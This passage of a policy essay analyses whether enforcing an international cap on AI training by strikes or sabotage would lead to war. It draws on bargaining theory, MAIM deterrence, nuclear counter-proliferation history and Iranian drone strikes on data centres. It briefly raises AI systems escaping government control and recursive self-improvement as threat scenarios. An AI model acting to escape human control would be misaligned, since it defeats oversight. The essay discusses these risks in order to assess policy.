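Whether a strike on a data centre widens into war depends mainly on how the target and its allies respond, and they may not care much whether the attacker had a legal case. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Political scientists have a standard theory of why disputes like this turn violent anyway.

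The political scientist James Fearon gave the best-known answer in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). To use invented numbers, suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 from fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 40 to each state, so both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 40.

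Two states may still fight because of private information. Each government knows more than its rival about its own forces and its willingness to accept losses, and it has a reason to exaggerate both to get better terms. If each state thinks it has a 65 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and expects to lose 10 by fighting, each values war at 55, and no division of the 100 can give both that much.

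They may also fight because one of them can't commit itself to a settlement. Suppose one state's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent next year. War will then be worth 80 to it, so its rival can expect at most 20. The rising state might sincerely offer to settle for 50, but nothing would hold it to that once it was stronger. Its rival would do better by fighting now, which is worth 40 to it, so it launches a preventive attack.

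### A suspected breach

Both problems arise when a coalition suspects another state of exceeding a cap on training. In the earlier example of the undeclared building, the host government knows what the 10,000 chips are training and the coalition doesn't. The host's denial is worthless as evidence, because it would deny a violation whether or not it was cheating. The coalition's threats are equally worthless as evidence that it would act, because a bluffing coalition would make them too.

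An inspection could settle how the chips are being used, but inspectors also see things the host has good reasons to hide. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives the example of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. More inspections would have given more assurance but also more chances to spy. The treaty the two governments signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors. Daley expects the same trade-off with AI and thinks better analytical tools could make it worse, since they let inspectors infer more secrets from the same records.

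Even after a thorough inspection, two governments could disagree about which of them would be stronger in a war. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). One government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. As a result, both could go to war expecting to win.

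Both sides have trouble making credible promises. If the host's model gave it a decisive military advantage, other states would have only the host's word that it wouldn't use that advantage. If the host gives up its chips, it has less to bargain with the next time the coalition wants something. MIRI's draft treaty helps with this on paper by requiring an attack to stop once the treaty's agency certifies that the forbidden work has ended.

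This is much less of a problem for a government that regulates its own developers, because it can demand records, and a firm that complies can go to court if the regulator breaks its word.

### When a strike looks worthwhile

A government deciding whether to bomb a site has to compare the danger it would remove with the danger it would create. In simplified form, striking pays if

p × r × L > C + q × W

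Here p is the chance that the forbidden project leads to catastrophe, r is the share of that chance the strike removes, and L is the loss in a catastrophe. C is the loss from the strike itself, q is the chance that the strike leads to a wider war, and W is the loss in that war.

In this example, L is 100 and W is 40, so the wider war is 40 per cent as bad as the catastrophe. A developer can rebuild or move, so r is 0.3. C is 0.5 and q is 5 per cent. The right-hand side is 0.5 + 2, or 2.5, and the left-hand side is 30 times p, so the strike is worthwhile if p is above about 8.3 per cent. All these numbers are guesses, and r is one of the least certain because it depends on how long a strike would delay the developer. Most of the right-hand side comes from the risk of war. If q were 1 per cent, the threshold for p would fall to 3 per cent.

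Now suppose the coalition puts p at 20 per cent and the host puts it at 1 per cent. By the coalition's estimate, a strike would prevent an expected loss of 6 and cause the coalition a loss of 2.5, so it threatens to strike and intends to follow through. By the host's estimate, the same strike would prevent an expected loss of only 0.3. The host concludes that the coalition must be bluffing, because no sensible government would accept a loss of 2.5 to prevent one of 0.3.

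The disagreement alone need not lead to war. A host that knew the coalition sincerely believed in a 20 per cent risk would expect the strike and might well back down. But a coalition that only wanted to hold back a competitor would also claim to believe in that risk, and the host will more readily suspect this motive because it thinks the danger is tiny. The coalition's best answer is probably to stop its own large training runs first and let outsiders check. A competitor only pretending to be afraid would be reluctant to do this. Strict regulation of a country's own developers could therefore make its threats against other countries more believable.

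### False alarms

The calculation so far assumes that the building contains a forbidden project. Suppose there are 1,000 large data centres in the world, within the range of estimates given earlier, and 2 per cent of them violate the cap. Suppose also that intelligence services detect 90 per cent of the violators and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the innocent sites.

They would then flag 18 of the 20 violators and 49 of the 980 innocent sites. Although the test is fairly accurate, only 18 of the 67 flagged sites, or 27 per cent, would be violators, because innocent sites are so much more common.

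If the coalition bombed a flagged site on this evidence alone, nearly three strikes in four would remove no danger but still carry the risk of war. The break-even value of p rises from 8.3 per cent to 31 per cent. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, 87 per cent of the sites that failed both would be violators. This is a strong argument for inspecting before striking, but it is weaker when the host refuses to let inspectors in, because an innocent government with military secrets might also refuse.

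The draft treaty's exception for "time-sensitive situations" removes the second check in the cases where a government is most alarmed. The same arithmetic applies to a domestic regulator, but its mistakes do far less harm. If it halts an innocent firm's training run, it can lift the order and pay compensation.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some writers think threats of sabotage could keep the peace without a treaty. The best-known version of this idea appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return.

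The argument is that states would fear a rival that alone had superintelligence, because it might quickly develop weapons that nobody could resist, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone, including its allies. They would not trust the rival's promises, so they would threaten to sabotage its project before it was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that states can carry out this threat. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A government that expected its project to be sabotaged would have less reason to start it.

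Sabotage would start small. According to passages of the original paper quoted in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, some leaders might consider physical attacks on data centres if milder measures failed, though Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks are probably unnecessary. In dire circumstances, states might turn to "broader hostilities" or threaten targets unconnected with AI. The AI Safety Newsletter, from Hendrycks's organisation, lists what stable deterrence would need, including clear escalation protocols, transparency about AI infrastructure, and data centres built away from cities.

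Critics doubt that states could carry out the threat on the scale required. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja envision cyberattacks and blocked supply chains more than bombing. Which side is right seems to depend on the aim, since interrupting one training run may take only one successful operation, while keeping a great power from trying again could well take hundreds.

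Another objection, made in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, is that rivals' poor view of each other's AI work could push states into early or mistaken attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this but say it is true of any race to superintelligence, not only of MAIM. That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it doesn't improve the evidence, and a regime that encourages states to act on intelligence reports will produce some attacks on innocent sites.

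Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to give in. The state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is successfully sabotaged, so it may as well defy the threat, since the sabotage might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that defiance harms the state in other ways. The state must spend heavily on protecting its project, which slows its research, and by refusing all negotiation it shows its rivals that harsher measures are justified. This reply works only if the state fears those harsher measures enough, so the deterrent effect comes from the higher, more dangerous steps of the escalation ladder.

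There is also a dispute about what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion" as the trigger, in which AI systems design their successors with no human involvement. David Abecassis, another critic they discuss, thinks this process could finish in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that deterrence can work even if the trigger is somewhat vague. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattacks on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

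The power grid is a weak comparison because anyone can recognise a nationwide blackout, while it is hard to tell from outside a laboratory how much of its research is automated. Hendrycks and Khoja's position on attribution has a related problem. They say that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who carried out an act of sabotage, since the risk of losing the project is a deterrent whoever is responsible. Yet they also want to use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A company whose training run fails for no clear reason may blame its own engineers, and in that case its government won't learn what other states are unwilling to tolerate.

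Like a treaty cap, MAIM depends on domestic regulation. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that treating a country as one decision-maker fits China fairly well, but that private companies make many of the key decisions in the United States. It predicts that Washington will take more control if China begins sabotage. Until Washington does, threatening it might not change what American companies do.

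### Who would attack, and when

MAIM assumes states would attack to stop a rival from getting superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The retitled RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

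Their framework has four variables: the size and character of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their finding that attacks are most likely if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for being first. He sees a dilemma here, because telling politicians how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. Supporters of a treaty cap face the same difficulty, because they have to persuade governments that superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify an unusually strict agreement. A government that believes this but can't get the agreement has a stronger motive for acting alone.

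The finding about monopolies also applies to the countries enforcing a cap. If the United States and China kept their own advanced programmes while preventing others from starting, a third country would see them as defending a monopoly. It would be more likely to believe they were acting out of fear if they had stopped their own programmes too.

In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND political scientist Karl Mueller describes three ways a state that fears a preventive attack can respond. It can disperse and harden its data centres so that an attack is likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival, for instance by sharing technology or opening its facilities. Mueller warns that these approaches conflict, since a state can't both fully protect its data centres and leave them vulnerable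 to show good faith.

Burdette and Demelash favour dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres if AGI depends on enormous computing sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise recommend making the American AI sector more resilient, without trying to win or slow the race. Resilience lowers r in the earlier calculation and makes a strike less attractive. This favours peace between rivals but makes a treaty harder to enforce, because a future violator would be harder to stop. MAIM, by contrast, discourages hardening. Its supporters also want data centres kept away from cities, while Mueller observes that a state might put likely targets near civilians to make its threats of retaliation more credible.

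Formal models of the AI race are mostly pessimistic. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the game less stable. The result for repeated rounds is surprising because repetition often helps cooperation by letting players punish cheating later. One possible reason is that if one side can win the race outright, there may be no later rounds.

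Root does find that conditions for cooperation can appear when he adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In that model, greater shared risk doesn't deter the race, and it widens the "suicide region", in which rational players deploy AGI although they expect to lose by it.

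A country that is sure its rival will deploy soon faces a catastrophe whether or not it deploys first, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision and only the prize for winning does. If its own restraint would lower the total risk, the size of the catastrophe matters again and cooperation becomes possible. A treaty cap is meant to create this second situation by giving each country some assurance that the rest will also hold back. The 2025 model suggests this assurance might not last, because verification slows the race during development but adds instability at the end, when a player could break out and deploy. Neither model uses data from real crises, so they are better at showing which assumptions lead to conflict than at estimating how likely it is.

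### Weak, allied and nuclear-armed targets

The risk of war differs greatly between targets, so a single value can't represent them all. The table below applies the same formula to four cases. L is 100 and C is 0.5 in every case, and the other numbers are again invented.

| Target | r | q | W | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak state without allies | 0.3 | 1% | 10 | 2% |
| State with a powerful ally | 0.3 | 5% | 40 | 8.3% |
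| Nuclear-armed state with one vital site | 0.3 | 20% | 80 | 55% |
| Nuclear-armed state with many sites | 0.1 | 20% | 80 | Never pays |

A weak state can do little to an attacker, so even a small chance of catastrophe seems to justify a strike. This makes weak states the most likely victims of false alarms. Force is also least necessary against them, because they can't make advanced chips and the coalition could usually stop selling them chips. But a poor state isn't always weak in this sense. Even without nuclear weapons, North Korea could do terrible damage to Seoul with conventional missiles.

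**Allied states.** When the host state has an ally, the outcome depends on a third government, which may not know in advance what it would do. The ally might fight to preserve its reputation for keeping promises, or it might decide that a data centre isn't worth a war. The attacker has to guess, and the host has a strong incentive to suggest that its ally is fully committed. But an ally that is also alarmed about the training run can resolve the dispute by pressing the host to stop, and the host will probably give in more readily to a protector than to an enemy.

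**Nuclear-armed states.** In the same collection of essays, Fearon argues that advanced AI will not end the protection that nuclear weapons give. Ending it would require either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand, so even a very capable AI couldn't reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could also add decoys or choose its moves at random. A nearly perfect missile defence would encourage enemies to deliver bombs in other ways, such as smuggling small ones into the country in advance.

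North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction won by whoever will accept more risk of nuclear war. In such an auction, caring more about the outcome can matter as much as having the stronger army.

If Fearon is right, a nuclear power has less reason to attack a rival's AI programme out of fear of conquest, because AI wouldn't enable the rival to conquer a state with a secure arsenal. But leaders would have to believe this, and Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon's argument also leaves out the danger that most worries supporters of a cap, which is that AI systems might threaten security as agents in their own right. He says he has no considered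 view on this, and a nuclear arsenal doesn't deter software that has escaped a government's control.

His auction suggests that enforcing a cap against a nuclear power would be exceptionally dangerous. Both sides would bid high, because the coalition would believe human survival was at stake, while the host might think it was defending its independence against countries that wanted to keep it weak. Limited sabotage is less likely than bombing to bring a nuclear response. Mueller thinks there is certainly some level below which attacks carry little or no nuclear risk, but neither side can be sure where it lies.

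### Whether to accept a risk of nuclear war

Yudkowsky is willing to strike even nuclear powers largely because his estimate of p is so high. He thinks superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. With p close to 100 per cent, striking a nuclear-armed state's one vital site passes the test in the table. Someone who puts p at 10 per cent would reject the same strike by a wide margin, even if they weighed the harms of extinction and nuclear war exactly as he does.

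The other main difference is how people count the loss. If L includes all the future generations that extinction would prevent, it might be 10,000 instead of 100. The break-even value for the nuclear-armed state with one site then falls from 55 per cent to about half of 1 per cent. At such values almost any suspicion justifies a strike, and small errors in p make the difference between peace and nuclear war, though a supporter would say that the low threshold simply reflects how bad extinction is. Fearon makes a similar point about capabilities. If analysts may assume that AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it at once, everywhere, and he thinks that assumption makes meaningful discussion of policy hard.

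The threat may also fail to make a state comply. If China gave the United States six months to close its leading AI laboratories or see them bombed, Washington would almost certainly refuse, because giving in would invite further ultimatums. It would probably speed up its research and hide its data centres. China would then have to back down, which would make its next threat less believable, or start a war between nuclear powers. A broad coalition with inspectors and a published rule would have a better case than China alone, but a nuclear power outside the treaty might still see the demand only as an ultimatum.

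Defenders can reply that doing nothing is also risky, and that an early warning might make the strike unnecessary, as Yudkowsky hoped. The warning could work if the other side believed it, but a nuclear-armed government that thinks the danger from AI is small will doubt the threat for the reasons given above, especially when carrying it out would hurt the threatening states most. Governments frightened enough to accept a nuclear risk would also be frightened enough to spend enormous sums on safety research, chip controls and inducements for reluctant states, so they could try those measures first.

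### Whether treaties need punishment

If force is too dangerous to use against the strongest states, a cap on AI needs another way to secure compliance. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states mostly try to keep the treaties they sign. When states fail, the usual causes are unclear rules, a lack of money or skill, or the time needed to make changes. They therefore recommended reporting, help and discussion more than punishment. Some breaches of an AI cap would fit this account well. A government might miscount a training run spread over several sites, or have no officials who knew how to check one.

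Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro described another way to enforce treaties in *Outcasting* (2011). States can deny a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation without using force, as the members of a trade agreement do when they withdraw privileges from a member that cheats. Cutting off the supply of advanced chips is a powerful way to do this, at least against states that still have to buy them. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would work partly in this way. It would enforce standards for distinguishing military from civilian AI, and firms would join to keep access to valuable markets.

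George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave the main argument on the other side in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states usually comply with treaties, but suspected that this was because most treaties require little. They called a treaty deep if it makes states behave very differently from how they would without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating, so the punishment must be larger to outweigh that gain, though it need not be violent.

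By this standard, MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations is very deep, since it forbids training models of a size that companies already sell. The agreement that Daley considers is much shallower. It would let the United States and China keep training large models if they declared the runs and allowed monitoring, and reporting and technical help might do a lot to sustain it. Daley adds that even this agreement needs a shared interest, because a country that expected a small lead to become permanent would prefer to keep its runs secret.

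The depth of a cap also depends on what each government believes about the danger. A government that thought superintelligence would probably kill its own citizens would gain nothing by building it, so it would need little punishment to stay within even a strict limit. If a government instead put the risk at 1 per cent and expected lasting military dominance, it would see the same limit as an enormous sacrifice. Losing access to foreign chips and markets would be unlikely to stop it, and force would be a very bad substitute if it also had nuclear weapons.

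## What happened when weapons limits were enforced against states

Governments have bombed, sabotaged and invaded other countries to stop weapons programmes, but more often they have cut off trade. Nearly all the cases concern nuclear weapons. Whether the target had accepted the limit matters a good deal for designing a treaty cap on AI training, and in the best-known case the attacker wasn't enforcing an agreed limit.

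### Osirak, 1981

Iraq had been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970, which committed it not to build nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites. In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, later known as Osirak. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started up, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in under two minutes.

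Israel had never joined the treaty. Its prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Israel was defending its people and would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction to use against it (quoted in Malin 2009, *Using Military Force to Prevent Proliferation*). The IAEA had testified that Iraq's safeguards were working satisfactorily.

In *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the UN Security Council called the raid a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the whole inspection system. It said Iraq was entitled to redress and asked Israel to open its nuclear sites to inspectors, but it imposed no penalty. All 15 members, including the United States, voted in favour.

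The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, but the conflict didn't widen. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate. Libya looked for partners for a revenge attack on Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest.

It is less clear that the raid kept Iraq from getting a bomb. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that Osirak was a poor source of plutonium. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. Estimates of the reactor's annual output ranged from 1 kilogram (the CIA) to 8 (Israel), and the Iraqis expected about 2. Diverting enough for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of heavy, radioactive rods in front of French technicians who worked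 there every day. France could have stopped supplying fuel as soon as it noticed.

After the raid on Osirak, Saddam Hussein brought back his leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a nuclear weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins. Soviet intelligence taught Iraq to disguise and disperse its factories.

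Jeremy Tamsett, who wrote what Reiter considers the best defence of the raid, points out that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. He thinks the loss of the reactor forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead, which proved too difficult. Working from new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer agrees in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route. But she also found that it prompted a covert weapons programme where none had existed, which had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear capability a decade later.

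Reiter thinks a weapons effort was already under way in 1981, because Saddam had ordered one in December 1979. That claim rests on the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist. Several people familiar with the programme have attacked his credibility, so Braut-Hegghammer's account seems more reliable. If she is right, the share of the danger that the Osirak strike removed (r in the earlier calculation) may have been positive for a few years and negative after that. Only the Gulf War, which Iraq brought on by invading Kuwait, stopped the programme that followed the strike.

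### Syria, 2007

On 6 September 2007, seven Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in Syria. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" that Syria, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, should have declared, according to NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*. So Syria had probably broken a rule it had accepted, but Israel acted without asking for an inspection and claimed no legal authority at the time.

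The intelligence described the building well but offered only weak evidence of its purpose. Spector and Cohen's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* reports that the CIA had only "low confidence" that Syria was pursuing a weapons programme, because it hadn't found the other facilities such a programme would need. George W. Bush had turned down an Israeli request that the United States bomb the building. In his memoir, quoted by Fuhrmann, Bush wrote that attacking a sovereign country without warning or justification "would create severe blowback".

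After bombing a Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007, Israel kept quiet because it feared Syrian retaliation and war, according to DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007*. It confirmed the raid only in 2018. Israeli officials had guessed that President Assad would hide the affair rather than explain an undeclared reactor, as long as nobody boasted about destroying it. Syria first said it had driven the planes away, then said they had hit a deserted military camp, according to Ynetnews. It bulldozed the site, stopped answering the IAEA's letters, and in more than ten years never retaliated, according to Calcalist's *Israel Confirms 2007 Attack on Syrian Nuclear Reactor*. No public evidence has emerged that Syria built another reactor.

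Secrecy probably helped keep the peace here. MIRI's draft treaty would eventually require an attacker to publish its purpose and targets, so the accused government could no longer pretend that nothing happened.

### Iraq after the Gulf War

Iraq after 1991 is the closest case to a treaty cap, because it had accepted a limit and later faced force for breaking it. The American-led coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait had bombed Iraqi nuclear sites, but many bombs missed, and some facilities survived because the United States didn't know about them. Security Council Resolution 687 then required Iraq, as a condition of the ceasefire, to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and admit inspectors. A near-total trade embargo would stay in place until it did. Iraq had just lost the war and had little choice but to agree.

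The inspectors found and destroyed much that the bombing had missed. Iraq also lied to them and blocked them, and the United States responded with force. In January 1993 the United States hit a uranium enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah with cruise missiles to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days, though only one of the targets seems to have been relevant to the nuclear programme. Neither attack started a wider war. But the inspectors had left just before the 1998 bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

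By 2002 the American and British governments were convinced that Iraq had rebuilt its weapons. Inspectors returned that November. They had found no active nuclear programme by March 2003, when the United States and Britain invaded. The UN Security Council had been unwilling to authorise the invasion, so the two governments claimed that Iraq's breaches of its disarmament obligations revived the Council's 1990 authorisation of force to liberate Kuwait.

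The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Sanctions and inspections had already disarmed the country, but the governments that had imposed them couldn't tell. Saddam had left it unclear whether he still had such weapons, partly to deter Iran. Iraq Body Count, which tallies reported deaths, has recorded more than 185,000 civilians killed by violence since the invasion.

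### North Korea, 1994

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. The crisis began when the IAEA found irregularities at North Korea's nuclear plants and asked for special inspections, and the country announced it would leave the treaty. The United States then considered bombing the nuclear complex at Yongbyon. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea, warned that an Osirak-style raid would lead the North Korean army to invade the South.

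The United States instead made a deal, the Agreed Framework of October 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006.

The freeze lasted eight years without a war, which compares well with what the Osirak raid achieved, although a supporter of force could argue that North Korea's nuclear test was the result of giving benefits to a state that cheats. A raid on Yongbyon would have risked a bombardment of Seoul and left any hidden sites intact.

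### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran had agreed under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. In a 2015 agreement with six powers, it also agreed to cap its uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent and its stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms in return for sanctions relief. Iran was keeping to the caps, according to IAEA inspectors, when the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iran then broke the caps one after another. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

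On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, claiming self-defence against an Iranian bomb that it said was close, and American aircraft hit the main enrichment sites on 22 June. The Security Council had authorised neither attack. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and, after giving warning, a volley at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire took hold on 24 June. By then the fighting had killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel, according to the two governments.

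The second war was much larger. On 28 February 2026, two days after nuclear talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to continue, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* reports that President Trump explicitly made regime change a goal, and that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said the aim was to "remove the existential threat posed by the terrorist regime in Iran". Davit Khachatryan, the lawyer who wrote the article, thinks the war was plainly illegal, so he may have picked the most damaging statements. But Trump did call on Iranians to "take over your government". Australia's prime minister supported the strikes for a narrower reason, which was that they would keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

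In eight months, the attackers' aims had grown from nuclear sites to the government. MIRI's draft treaty bans regime change, but that ban would be hard to uphold if an attacker's aims grew this way after fighting began. Malin had warned in 2009 that limited strikes demand far less of an attacker than regime change does, but can easily lead to it.

Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and other Gulf states, as Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reported. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum of broad principles for ending the war, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites. Tehran replied that they could come only after a final deal, according to ABC 10 News' *UN nuclear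 boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

By mid-November Iran was refusing even to discuss nuclear inspections. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen* reported that inspectors had lately been able to visit only the Bushehr power station, though they most wanted to check the uranium close to weapons grade. Iran blamed the security situation. News.at's *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab* reported that it also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. The IAEA does not know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant is. Lebanon24's *Tehran Ties Nuclear Inspections to Security Guarantees* reported that Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, now considers it necessary to study leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

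The June 2025 attacks on Iran destroyed a lot of equipment and may have delayed a bomb by years. But inspectors can no longer say roughly how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is, as they could before the attacks. Enforcing an AI treaty with airstrikes would carry the same risk, because a government that had just lost one data centre would have little reason to show inspectors the others.

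### The war reaches the data centres

On 1 March 2026, one day into the war, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in retaliation. Amazon said that two sites in the Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landed near a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Cloud companies divide each region into separate groups of buildings so that a fire or flood in one leaves the others running. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that the attack took two of the three groups in Amazon's Emirati region offline at once. The attack disrupted services including banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery.

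Iran confirmed that it had aimed at Amazon's cloud. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) reports that Iran also published a list of "tech targets", including facilities of Microsoft, Google, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle. Iran considered them legitimate targets because they were "functional extensions of adversarial power". It had some basis for linking Amazon's cloud to the American military, which runs the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude there. The military hasn't disclosed whether the strikes affected its work, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

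None of this enforced a limit on AI. The dispute was about uranium and the survival of a government, and the damaged sites were general cloud facilities that nobody has publicly linked to a large training run. The case is relevant to escalation because a conflict over one technology spread within a day to the computing infrastructure of countries that had not announced themselves as parties to it. UNIDIR warns that cloud computing makes such spread more likely, because the computers a military relies on may be in neutral states.

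If a coalition airstrike destroyed a government's training site, an obvious response would be to attack the coalition's own data centres, which would be just as easy to hit and probably more numerous. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, points out that data centres have addresses that drones can target.

### Counting the attacks

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tested what leads governments to attack nuclear programmes. Their dataset covers 1941 to 2000 and includes every case they identified in which a country struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Attacks and serious plans were more likely if the two countries had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged. The estimate for earlier violent conflict was 2.845 with a standard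 error of 1.006, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Another team reproduced that figure in 2020 (replication record for Fuhrmann and Kreps). The team used the original data and code, so it confirmed the calculation but did not test the two researchers' judgements about how to code each case.

In an earlier version, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported the more surprising result that neither fear of retaliation nor fear of condemnation seemed to deter attackers. Fuhrmann's own case histories suggest otherwise. The United States did not attack China's programme in the 1960s, or North Korea's in 1994, partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. India never went ahead, partly because it feared international condemnation.

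The contradiction may come from the coding, because the combined category counts a raid that a government planned and cancelled the same as one it carried out. That makes it useful for finding what makes governments want to attack, but poorly suited to finding what stops them. The cancelled raids also matter in themselves, since Fuhrmann thinks a strike on Kahuta could well have led to war between India and Pakistan.

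In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The attacks that delayed a programme came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when international law is least likely to excuse them.

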